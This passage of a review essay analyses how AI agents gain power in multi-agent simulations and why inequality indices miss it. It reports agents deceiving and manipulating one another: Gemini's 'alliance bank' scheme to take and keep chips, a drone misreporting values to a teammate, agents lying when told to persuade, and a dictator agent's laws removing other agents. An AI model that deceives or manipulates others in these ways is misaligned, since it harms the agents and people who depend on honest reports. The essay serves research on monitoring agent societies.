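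When a player in these games called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes followed the call, compared with 24% expected by chance. This suggests that one agent can often move a majority with a message. But some of the followers may have already planned to vote that way, and the average does not show whether the same agent led round after round.

Fu used the network of votes to study influence in *Who's the Impostor?*. In each of 90,720 games, four players with one vote each tried to identify the one who had received a different secret word. Players who were more central in the voting network had more effective coalitions, with a correlation of about 0.87. Part of this correlation is probably built into the measures, because an agent whose vote others share is likely to score high on both. The games were also too short for lasting control.

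### Elimination games with equal starts

In a game that removes one player per round, a group can carry out nested pacts one after another. Four of seven agents can vote out the other three, and then three of those four can vote out the fourth.

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, ran 999 games of this type with 49 models. Seven anonymous players talk privately in pairs, address the group and then vote to eliminate someone. After five eliminations, the eliminated players choose the winner from the remaining two. Everyone has one vote and no other resources, so the players start as equals.

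GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players had an equal chance. GPT-5.2, second in the skill ranking, won 31% of its games. These are large advantages, but the winner did not necessarily control the eliminations. A player can also reach the final by seeming harmless while others eliminate players, and the agents that an aggressive alliance has removed have power in the final vote.

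Agents may also form alliances without making promises. In the final votes, Murphy found that a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist if the same company had made both models (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points, not clearly different from zero, for Anthropic finalists. Since the names were anonymous, similar ways of writing or reasoning may explain the effect better than loyalty to a company. If so, a society with many agents from one company could contain a voting bloc that nobody had organised.

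In So Long Sucker, a game from 1950, betrayal is almost unavoidable. Its four inventors included Shapley and Shubik, who also created the power index named after them. Four players start with the same number of chips, make agreements that nobody can enforce, and try to be the last one left. According to *So Long Sucker* (2024), an analysis of the endgame, the number of chips a player has is not correlated with winning, and a player can win with none. Equal chip counts are therefore weak evidence that players are in equally strong positions.

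*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports 146 games among four models. The table shows how often each model won for each starting number of chips.

| Model | 3 chips each | 5 chips each | 7 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

In the longer games, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later. It then declared the bank closed and won. Gemini used the alliance to gain an advantage, but the scheme also made holdings unequal. The win rates for seven chips are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten games. Seven wins out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

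The bank disappeared when four copies of Gemini played one another. Over 16 games, they talked constantly about taking turns fairly, and each seat won about a quarter of the time. The players started equal and formed alliances, but none became dominant, so Gemini's success against other models probably depended on differences in ability.

Failure to form an alliance can also leave one player in control. In 605 further games, a human faced three language models and won 88.4% of the time. The models could have combined against the human, but they aimed 86% of their captures at one another. Random targeting would have produced about two thirds while all four players remained. Only about one session in ten ended in a completed game, but nearly all the people who quit did so before anyone had been eliminated, so people quitting because they were losing doesn't explain the result.

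### Alliances in communities that produce and share

Agents in the simulation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, can turn an alliance into physical control. Twenty-five GPT-4o agents work in three factories and must spend about one unit of cash a day to survive. They begin with 7 to 9 units each, so the initial Gini coefficient is at most about 0.06. An agent may give cash to another or attack it, and the probability that an attack succeeds is

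P = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y))

where x is the attacker's cash and y is the target's. Two agents with equal cash have even odds. A lead of one unit raises the attacker's chance to 73%, and a lead of two units raises it to 88%. A successful attacker removes the target and takes all its cash, while a failed attack has no effect.

Under these rules, outnumbering a target helps even when no agent is richer than another. If five agents attack a sixth that has the same cash, and their attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. An agent that could direct such an alliance could threaten anyone in the community without being richer than its victims. But carrying out the threat would double the successful attacker's cash, and the Gini coefficient would begin to rise.

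In the logs, agents form many alliances, but few are reliable. In one run where the researchers had told agents to disregard benevolence, agent 9 sent agent 12 a gift to strengthen their alliance. On day 24, agent 12 thanked agent 9 for its support, and agent 9 attacked it with the message "Sorry, it's just business." In another run, an agent told to value power invited a second agent to join it in attacking a third, and attacked the second instead.

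Some agents sought protection by flattering the strong. One wrote to another, "Your strength inspires me," and proposed a supportive alliance. Across the runs, flattery was more common when agents were told to value benevolence (r = 0.79), and betrayal was more common when they were told to value power (r = 0.87). GPT-5 classified the behaviour, and the researchers found no errors in the 30 segments they checked by hand.

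Cash holdings did not stay equal. The communities' average Gini coefficient of cash fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 as Zhang and colleagues instructed more agents to value tradition. The results describe whole communities and do not identify any agent that stayed in charge of one.

Kinship can give agents allies from the start. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, 12 of the 18 agents belong to two clans of six, and the other six have no kin. The paper scores an agent's "decision authority" by how closely others follow its proposals. In one version of the simulation, all the agents start the 30 rounds with the same skills.

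When the agents had equal skills, 34.2% of proposals stayed within a clan and only 6.9% went between clans, even though there are more possible pairs across the clans than within them. Another 34.3% passed between clan members and unaligned agents. The unaligned agents readily accepted the clans' proposals and did not form a bloc of their own, which gave the clans a chance to steer outsiders as well as their own members.

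An agent's decision authority depended strongly on how many proposals it made, although part of this link comes from how the study calculates the authority score. The agent's accumulated payoff had no clear effect, which supports the idea that influence can develop separately from wealth.

The evidence that clan ties themselves produced authority is weaker. In the main analysis with equal skills, clan members had more authority if they also rated the others in their community as close and trustworthy. The effect disappeared when the groups had different skills. In a comparison of three models with equal skills, it was much smaller and at best marginally significant. Another table in the study gives identical values for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on four measures, which looks like a copying error and makes the comparison harder to trust.

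Authority remained uneven over the 30 rounds, but the study describes a favoured core and a periphery, with no single ruler. Agents with equal skills could still receive unequal payoffs, because each community pooled its output and divided it according to its members' preferences.

### Who shaped a coalition agreement

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) traces the clauses of an agreement back to the parties that wanted them, whereas the simulations above mostly record who won or who followed whom. Its agents represent three parties that formed a government after the 2019 Flemish election. Each agent was trained on its party's manifesto, and the three negotiated 22 policy topics over four rounds. A formateur, the negotiator who leads coalition talks, drafted the agreement.

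A second language model then compared each clause with the manifestos and the parties' opening positions. A party received three points for a clause that survived intact, two for a weakened one, and one for a clause that blended its ideas with other parties'. Clauses without a source in any manifesto scored nothing. The table shows average shares over three simulations.

| Party | Seats | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence |
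|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 35 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 19 | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 16 | 22.9% | 28.2% |

N-VA came first in all three simulations, but the parties did not start equal. N-VA had the most seats, and the formateur ran on the N-VA model with instructions to act as a neutral broker. The formateur also received every party's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power.

N-VA led the coalition without dominating it. The other two parties together accounted for 60% of the traceable influence, and influence was spread more evenly than seats, with Gini coefficients of 0.08 and 0.18 respectively. This is possibly because N-VA needed both partners. The coalition had 70 of 124 seats, and losing even Open Vld would have left it with 54, nine short of a majority.

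These shares are rough because the scoring gives a clause on animal welfare the same weight as one on education, 29% of the classified provisions had no manifesto source, and no human experts checked the labels. The design also cannot separate the advantage of having more seats from that of drafting the agreement. In early tests, a formateur without party training favoured moderate parties even though it received the same power indices, which suggests that the choice of drafter matters. Giving the parties equal seats and rotating the role of formateur would show how much of N-VA's lead came from drafting the agreement.

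## Private information and persuasion

Members of a voting pact have to keep their promise even when they would prefer to vote differently. An agent that uses information to influence the others doesn't need them to go against their preferences, because they do what it wants by following their own judgement. It may know something they don't, it may control what they hear, or they may follow its lead when nobody knows which choice is better. The table gives an invented example of each case, in a group where every member holds 20 units.

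| Route | Message | Belief | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what others do not | A has learned that B would pay up to 15 for a tool, and asks for 14 | B thinks A will not go lower | B pays 14 | A gets almost all the gain from the trade |
| Controlling what others hear | Only A can inspect the north field, and it reports a flood there | The others think the north field is useless | They choose the south field | A has the north field to itself |
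| Being followed when nobody knows better | A always suggests meeting on Tuesday | The others come to see Tuesday as the custom | They suggest Tuesday too | The group meets on Tuesdays |

The sequence can break at any step. B may refuse to pay 14, the others may check the north field, and another agent may suggest Thursday just as often.

### Knowing what the other side will accept

Knowing the worst terms another agent will accept is most useful to an agent that can make a final offer. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had two copies of the same model bargain over a single item. The seller knew its own cost, the buyer knew what the item was worth to it, and any price in between would benefit both. In one version, both agents also learned that such a price existed, and in another, they learned each other's exact figures. When only two messages were allowed,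 the first agent proposed a price and the second could only accept or reject it.

When a GPT-5.1 seller made the offer, its average share of the gain in completed deals rose from 68.8% with the limited information to 97.3% with the exact figures. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. Both agents had the same information, but only the proposer could use it, much as an agenda setter gets the most from a voter whose limit it knows. Counteroffers made the split more even. With six messages and exact figures, GPT-5.1 sellers received 74.5% when they moved first and 32.6% when they moved second. The effect was smaller for Grok 4.7, whose sellers still received 98.7% when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second. An agent that alone had the exact figures could still receive less than its partner if it moved second.

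Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had a supplier and a purchaser negotiate a price over up to ten rounds and gave one side an advantage. The purchaser's price ceiling was 80 above the supplier's cost. The supplier's share of that difference was highest when it knew the ceiling, at 56% in one setting and 68% in the other. Less complete information had inconsistent effects. In one setting, suppliers that knew the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, but did not know its ceiling, closed almost no deals. With only three runs per condition, the pattern is suggestive at best.

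Information about the other side's priorities is harder to use than information about a single limit. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A score of 0 means a deal no better than walking away, and 1 means the agent's ideal deal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

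| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which could be due to chance, but the standard errors make a gain very unlikely. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's advantage disappears.

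The sellers understood the buyers. Cosentino and colleagues used another model to extract the agents' beliefs from their written reasoning, and by the middle of a negotiation informed buyers were right about the other side's main priorities more than 70% of the time. Informed sellers took longer to work out the buyer's priorities but were also more accurate than uninformed sellers. Sellers then moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much that they valued in return. The final price followed the first price that either side mentioned far more closely than it followed how much price mattered to either side.

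Requiring agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer did not fix this. Among informed agents, it raised the rate of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model. A model that plans several offers ahead might do better with the same list.

Private information had a limited role in a large study of supply-chain bargaining too. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer in which only the buyer knew whether expected demand was high (80 units) or low (40). They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. A high-demand buyer has a reason to imitate a low-demand one, because the seller will ask for less money if it thinks there is less to share. A low-demand buyer has to convince the seller that its demand really is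 low.

The models partly followed this logic. Judging by their reasoning, high-demand buyers pretended to have low demand in an average of 13.8% of turns, while low-demand buyers tried to signal their true demand in 64.7%. But buyers rarely kept their demand secret for long. Those that made the first offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, which made their type nearly obvious to the seller. Theory predicts that rational buyers in this game will also reveal their type, so doing so was not necessarily a mistake.

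In the main experiment, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers received 53.5% of the gain on average. The averages by developer ranged from 40% for OpenAI's models to 70% for Alibaba's. The buyer's type accounted for only 2% of the variation in the division that was explained by the conditions Liang and Xu varied, while patience, meaning how slowly each side's payoff shrank with delay, accounted for 90%.

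Those percentages overstate what the study shows about either factor. All the conditions together explained about 15% of the total variation, so patience explained roughly 14% of the total. The buyer was also the informed side in every negotiation, so the 2% measures the difference between two secrets. Measuring the value of having a secret would require a comparison with buyers who had none.

Although buyers knew more than sellers, they accepted loss-making deals more often, in 5.1% of negotiations against 1.4%. To use that information, a buyer has to work out its expected sales, whereas a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs. Two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, made nearly all of these errors.

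### Controlling what others hear

An agent needs less bargaining skill if it controls the facts another agent acts on. Huang and colleagues tested this with two simulated drones exploring a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sent four target cells to the first drone, which alone could see the map. The first drone passed the targets and their values to the second, which chose a cell, and the first then chose from the rest. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

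In eight runs of four rounds each, the first drone misreported 72 of 128 values, or 56%. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In the first round of one run, it reported a cell worth 2 as worth nothing and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone relied on the report and took the cell worth 1, and the first drone took the cell worth 2. The same thing happened in all four rounds of that run, so the first drone finished with 8 points and the second with 4.

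The false reports did not lower the team's total score in this run, because the drones took the two best cells every time, but they changed which drone got which cell. With honest reports, the second drone would presumably have used its first choice to take every cell worth 2, and would have won by 8 points to 4. The Gini coefficient of the scores is 0.17 in both cases, so it reflects the inequality but not the deception that determined which drone won.

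Some of the false reports may have been mistakes. In the last round, the first drone reported a hazard worth −1 as worth 1, which could have lost the team points if the second drone had gone there. The first drone had the same incentives in all eight runs, so its false reports can't be compared with the error rate of a drone that had nothing to gain from lying.

Agents can mislead even those who have other sources of information. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested pairs of agents in five environments. In three, one agent asked another to approve something the other had grounds to reject: a plan that raised data-protection problems, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered method. In the remaining two, the agents were equals. Two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users in one, and two research agents shared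 a forum and files in the other.

The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion (arguments and framing), deception (false facts) or coercion (threats and penalties). In baseline runs, the same agent made its request in the review environments without instructions to influence the other agent, and negotiated fairly in the meeting. The table gives the increase in approvals over the baseline in percentage points, averaged over the three review environments, followed by the results of the meeting negotiations.

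| Instruction | Increase in approvals, all runs | Increase in approvals, runs with a valid attempt | Got its preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

In the baseline, the first agent got its preferred time in only 2.7% of negotiations. Persuasion and coercion often succeeded, but they also caused many negotiations to end without a meeting. Deception was the most effective method in both kinds of task.

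The reviewers were much better at resisting threats than false facts. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and they never gave a threat as the reason for an approval. Many agents lied even when their instructions forbade it, and 57% of the persuasion runs in the review environments contained a false claim. Excluding those runs hardly changed the effect of persuasion, which suggests that honest arguments also persuaded the reviewers.

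Persistence probably accounts for part of these increases. A baseline run ended with the reviewer's first decision, while an agent instructed to influence the reviewer could continue after a rejection, up to a limit of eight turns. Because these agents were following instructions, the results show what they can do but not how often they would do it unprompted.

In the research environment, the first agent tried to persuade its colleague to pursue an unproductive direction. Persuasion raised the colleague's switching rate by 21.4 percentage points on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the increase was over 62 points, while GPT-5.4 and several other models had little or no effect as persuaders. The agents had the same rank and workspace, yet one could change what the other worked on. A reviewer can keep its veto and still be influenced in a similar way, because its decisions depend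 on facts that another agent supplies. However, each conversation was separate and involved only two agents, so Smith and colleagues could not observe whether the influence would last or spread through a group.

### Being followed when nobody knows better

An agent can also be influential without knowing or hiding anything. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game in which 24 agents gradually settle on one of three meaningless five-letter labels. No label is correct, and the prompt contains no offer of a reward and no instruction to agree.

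Each agent remembers the last 20 labels it heard. In every interaction, the program picks a speaker and a listener at random, so all agents have the same chance to speak. The speaker uses its memory to choose one label to say. The listener adds that label to its own memory and drops the oldest one. Eight agents run on each of three models from the same family. Each model has its own label, and at the start its agents' memories contain only that label.

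Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials for each of seven model families. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's label least often. Among the Gemma 4 models, the largest won 78% of the trials, compared with 33% expected by chance. In games with two models and two labels, Claude Opus 5 won 81% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5 won 67% of the time against GPT-5 mini.

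As a control, the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Their win rates were 0.39, 0.36 and 0.25, reasonably close to one third each. Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69% on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, against 85% for Gemma 4 31B, but neither had a clear advantage in the game. Size may therefore matter more in this game than how well a model answers questions.

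To explain the results, Minegishi and colleagues estimated an "assertion strength", w, for each model. It measures how much an agent favours the most common label in its memory. Suppose 60% of an agent's memory is one label and the rest is another. With w = 0, the agent would say the first label 60% of the time. The smallest Gemma model (w = 2.52) would say it 72% of the time, and the largest (w = 3.44) 77%. Agents with a high w keep repeating their original label after other labels start entering their memories, so the rest of the group hears it more often.

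The researchers describe the group with the replicator equation, which biologists use to model how successful types spread through a population:

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ (wₖxₖ − Σₗ wₗxₗ²)

Here xₖ is label k's share of what the agents say, wₖ is the strength of the model that started with it, and one unit of the time τ is 20 rounds, about as long as it takes to replace a whole memory. A label's pull is its share multiplied by its model's strength. The label grows if its pull is above the average, in which each label's pull is weighted by its share, and shrinks if it is below.

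For the three Gemma models, every share starts at one third. The middle model has a strength of 3.19, so the pulls are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and their average is 1.02. The largest model's label initially grows at 13% per unit of time and the middle one's at 5%, while the smallest one's shrinks at 18%. The leading label's pull grows with its share, so a small initial advantage can end in complete agreement.

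The equation leaves out chance, which lets weaker models win some trials. Its predictions for each round correlated at 0.65 with the actual changes in the Gemma trials. But the researchers estimated the strengths from the same trials, so the correlation is a consistency check, not an independent test. The equation also credits each label to the model that started with it, even after agents running on other models have adopted it. It fits poorly in the 7% to 9% of trials that the smallest model won. The method also failed to separate the large and medium models in the commercial families.

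These results mostly concern a class of eight agents with the same model and the same starting label. No member speaks more often than anyone else, and the group might well reach the same result without any one of them. The eight form a bloc that nobody organised or leads. A smaller test comes closer to measuring individual influence, because it had only three agents, one for each Gemma model. When all three had the same memory length, the largest model's agent won 69% of 36 trials. But each trial settles only one convention, and lasting dominance would require the same agent to keep winning as new questions arose.

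### When an information advantage changes holdings

An agent can influence the choice of a label, a meeting time or a line of research without moving any money. An informed agent could also deliberately keep holdings equal by using what it knows only for such decisions.

An advantage in setting prices is much harder to hide. Suppose two agents hold 20 units each and make one trade per round, which creates a gain of 5 units. One agent always knows the other's limit and takes 68% of the gain, the highest share in the supplier experiment. After one round they hold 23.4 and 21.6 units, and the Gini coefficient of their holdings is 0.02. After ten rounds they hold 54 and 36, and the coefficient is 0.10. The Gini coefficient of their payoffs is 0.18 from the first round, so a record of payoffs would reveal the advantage sooner than a record of holdings.

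This happens only if the same agent keeps the advantage. In the two-message bargaining game, GPT-5.1 sellers with exact information received 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they did not. If two agents took turns making the offer, the split would be extremely unequal in every round, but each agent would end up with about half of the total gain and neither would dominate the other.

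Markets can turn an information advantage into money quickly. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets in which sellers know better than customers which service the customers need, as a mechanic often does. The customers, which ran on GPT-5.1, paid attention to prices but overlooked the reason to cheat that profit margins gave sellers. Far fewer sellers shared most of the business than in experiments with people, which would soon make holdings unequal. The concentration may have more to do with customers chasing low prices than with the sellers' expertise, since every seller had that expertise and prices were lower than in the human markets.

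A single secret is a poor basis for lasting dominance because an agent often reveals it by using it, as the supply-chain buyers did with their opening offers. An agent that controls a channel receives new private facts every round, and its advantage lasts until the others can check what it tells them. SovSim's peasants could not check their king's figure for the pool, whereas the agents in AgentElect could check their leader's harvest report in later cycles.

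## What the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index miss

The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index are calculated only from how much each agent holds. Two societies with the same holdings therefore get the same scores, even if one decides everything by majority vote and the other obeys a single agent. An observer who relies on these scores can miss an agent that dominates others with equal holdings, or suspect dominance where holdings are merely unequal.

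### One list of holdings, five societies

Suppose five agents, A to E, hold 20 units each and settle common questions by majority vote. The table describes five versions of this society, each with a different nonmonetary advantage for A.

| Version | A's advantage | Who decides | Gini | Herfindahl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last mover | After the others have drawn from a common pool, A may take everything left | A can empty the pool in any round | 0 | 0.2 |
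| Veto holder | Every decision needs A's vote as well as a majority | A with any two others, and A alone can block | 0 | 0.2 |
| Proxy holder | D and E have permanently given A their votes | A alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bloc leader | A, B and C vote as most of the three prefer, and B always follows A | A alone, as long as B and C keep their promises | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sole relay | Every message passes through A, which can change or withhold it | Any three agents, using the facts that A lets them have | 0 | 0.2 |

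No other formula applied to the same list could tell the five versions apart, because the list is identical in all of them. The versions differ in their rules, promises and channels of communication.

The indices also ignore which agent holds what. One definition of the Gini coefficient, which *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) uses to study a decentralised AI network, makes this easy to see:

G = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ L(p) dp

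L(p) is the share of total wealth held by the poorest fraction p of the agents. The calculation ranks the agents by wealth but does not record which agent holds which amount. If A holds 60 units and the others hold 10 each, A and E can swap everything they own without changing G.

### Leverage that goes unused

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) compares groups that differ in which agents can make laws. Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units per round from its catch or savings to survive. The laws are short computer programs that can limit catches, move savings or remove an agent from the group. In the harshest setting, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28 units per round, but five agents need 35.

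Some groups had no laws, some passed laws by majority vote, and some had a dictator that could enact laws without a vote. The program also blocked any law that would have removed the dictator. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' total catches in the harshest setting.

| Model | No laws | Majority vote | Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.115 | 0.117 | 0.020 |
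| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.027 | 0.103 | 0.318 |
| Average of eight models | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.112 |

With GPT-5.4 Mini, the Gini coefficient was almost the same whether nobody made the laws, everybody made them by majority vote, or one agent made them as dictator. Every run ended after seven rounds in all three cases, so the dictator probably did little with its power. With GPT-5.4 Nano, the coefficient was lower under a dictator, although the figure for majority vote has a margin of error of 0.15.

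With Qwen 3.5 122B, the Gini coefficient tripled. Four of the five dictator runs reached round 12 without anyone starving, but fewer than two agents remained on average, so the dictator's laws must have removed the others. Removed agents stop fishing, which makes the total catches unequal. The dictator in the GPT-5.4 Mini groups had the same rights, but the coefficient would not have revealed that dictatorship. Each figure for a single model comes from only five runs, and the averages for majority vote and dictatorship differ by less than the margin of error of either.

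An agent can also wait until the end to use its leverage, as SovSim's GPT-4o king did, in which case the indices register its dominance too late. A dominant agent that looks ahead has good reason to wait, because taking a large share early would give the others time to respond.

### Equality after a collapse

Neither index depends on the total amount of resources. If all five agents drop from 20 units each to 2, the Gini coefficient is still 0 and the Herfindahl index is still 0.2. If they all drop to 0, both indices are undefined because their formulas divide by the total. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026), which applies the Gini coefficient to how often a group consults each member, leaves it undefined when the group consults nobody. If a monitoring program instead reported a Gini coefficient of 0 when every agent had run out of resources, the result would look the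 same as when they all had equal shares.

A collapse can lower the Gini coefficient because it leaves agents less time to become unequal. When the lake in Rehm's simulation stayed large and there were no laws, groups running on Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted 2.6 rounds on average, none survived, and the Gini coefficient was 0.048. Groups running on Qwen 3.5 Flash always lasted all 12 rounds, with an average of 4.6 of the five agents alive at the end, but their coefficient was 0.121 (margin of error 0.09).

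Faulkner and colleagues found a clearer difference when they enlarged AgentElect's groups to 20 agents running on GPT-4.1. Groups without a leader always emptied the lake in the first cycle, and the equality of their catches, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient, was 0.85. Groups with elected leaders lasted 5.6 of the six cycles and caught 61% more fish, but their catches were less equal, at 0.70.

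No dominant agent caused the collapse in those leaderless groups, but SovSim's kings showed that an agent's power can ruin a group without leaving that agent much richer than the others.

### Counting the wrong holders

Suppose ten agents hold 10 units each, but six follow the same human operator and the other four each have their own. Counting by agent gives a Gini coefficient of 0 and a Herfindahl index of 0.1. Counting by operator gives holdings of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and both indices are 0.4. If one operator controlled all ten agents, the Herfindahl index by operator would be 1, but the Gini coefficient would again be 0 because there would be only one holder.

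This problem arose on Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Hacking Moltbook*, a review of the site's exposed database by the security firm Wiz, reports that 17,000 human owners were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents. Even if every agent were equally active, the Herfindahl index would be at least 88 times as high when calculated by owner rather than by agent. Gal Nagli of Wiz called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

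The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* interprets these figures as a sign of heavy centralisation. The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show that alone, because ownership would be equal if every owner had exactly 88. But anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script, so the number of accounts was a poor measure of how many independent participants there were.

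The list of holders can also omit the most powerful party. Wiz found a key in the site's public code that let anyone read and change the whole database. Someone with that key could have rewritten what the agents posted without owning an agent or casting a vote.

### Counting the wrong resource

Lei and Lei predicted that the Gini coefficient of activity scores on AITRAP would exceed 0.7. It did not, although the four highest-scoring agents had about half of the total score. The Gini coefficient of the number of contributions did exceed 0.7.

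Moltbook's Gini coefficient also depends on what researchers count. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports 0.84 for posts and comments, compared with 0.47 on Reddit. One agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, nearly 20 times as many as the most active Reddit user in the comparison. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, for the upvotes that agents received.

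*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found no lasting leaders on the platform, although these numbers make it look as if a few agents ran it. Influence was brief, and agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. An agent that writes thousands of posts does not dominate the others if they don't change their behavior in response.

### Applying the indices to activity

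An observer could apply both formulas to votes, delegations, messages or work instead of money. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) measured the concentration of work in about 98,000 runs with 8 to 512 agents. It recorded more than 1.5 million coordination events, in which agents delegated subtasks or revised, contradicted or merged earlier claims. A claim is any intermediate piece of reasoning, such as a proposed solution or a criticism.

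The Gini coefficient of the agents' contributions rose from 0.20 in groups of 8 to 0.39 in groups of 512. In the largest groups, the most active tenth did 29% of the work, about three times an equal share. Venkatesh and Cui call these agents intellectual elites, which seems a strong term for such a moderate concentration of work.

As group size increased, the effective number of contributors fell from 88% of the group to 64%, which means work became more concentrated. If this measure is the usual inverse of the Herfindahl index, the index still fell from about 0.14 to 0.003, because its minimum is much lower in a large group.

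Venkatesh and Cui explain the concentration by agents' preference for claims that have already attracted attention. In their model, the probability that an agent works on claim i next is

P(i) = xᵢ^β / Σⱼ xⱼ^β

where xᵢ is the number of earlier events that built on the claim. If β is zero, every claim is equally likely to be chosen. Their estimate for GPT-4o-mini is 0.16, which makes a claim with 100 earlier events about twice as likely to attract the next one as a claim with a single event. Agents whose claims get early attention can therefore become central without any appointment or payment. A record of money would not reveal them, but a record of work does.

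An agent can do more work than the others without making more of the decisions. The study counts the claims that each agent produces, so an agent can score high even if the others reject all of its claims. An agent that merges competing claims helps determine which ideas survive, but each merger adds only one claim to its total, even the largest in the data, which combined 33 claims.

An agent's position in the network can also have little effect on the measure. In a star network, all communication passes through one central agent, while in a fully connected network every agent can contact every other. With GPT-4o-mini, the most active tenth of agents did 32% of the work in both networks.

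### Thresholds and positions

The table gives the Gini coefficient of three other quantities for the five societies with equal holdings, assuming that each agent writes ten messages. Voting power is the Shapley–Shubik index, calculated from the official rules and recorded delegations.

| Version | Votes | Voting power | Messages written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last mover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto holder | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
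| Proxy holder | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bloc leader | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sole relay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting votes reveals only the proxy holder, while calculating voting power also reveals the veto holder. The relay would stand out if the messages it forwards counted as its own, since it would have 50 messages and the others 10 each, for a Gini coefficient of 0.36. But a relay that changed messages would score the same as one that forwarded them unaltered.

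The indices can rank societies in the wrong order even when votes are the right thing to count. Suppose three agents share 100 votes and a decision needs 51.

| Votes | Who can pass a decision | Gini | Herfindahl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | Any two agents | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 51, 25, 24 | The first agent alone | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Both indices are lower in the second group, where one agent decides everything. They change gradually as votes move from one agent to another, but control changes abruptly when an agent reaches 51 votes.

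*Decentralization illusion in Decentralized Finance* (2022) studies polls in which holders of a digital token vote. Besides the Gini coefficient, it measures the largest voter's share, which would reveal the agent with 51 votes, and when that voter votes relative to everyone else. Voting order can matter, and a list of amounts doesn't include it.

Applying the indices to voting power solves the threshold problem when the rules are known. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) does this, measuring power with the Shapley–Shubik index, and notes that the Gini coefficient of voting power reaches its maximum only if there is a dictator. In the example above, this coefficient would be 0 for the first group and 0.67 for the second, which is the maximum for three agents.

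The result still depends on the power index. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) uses the Deegan–Packel index, which counts only winning groups that would lose if any member left. The index assumes these groups are equally likely and divides the power in each equally among its members. In the society with a veto holder, there are six such groups, each containing A and two others, so A has 1/3 of the power and each of the others has 1/6. The sum of the squared shares is 0.22, barely above the 0.2 of a society without a veto, whereas Shapley–Shubik shares give 0.4.

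These calculations detect more because they start from the groups that can pass a decision rather than a list of holdings. They cannot detect a secret pact among A, B and C, a relay that changes messages, or a last mover whose advantage does not come from voting.

### When wealth reveals dominance

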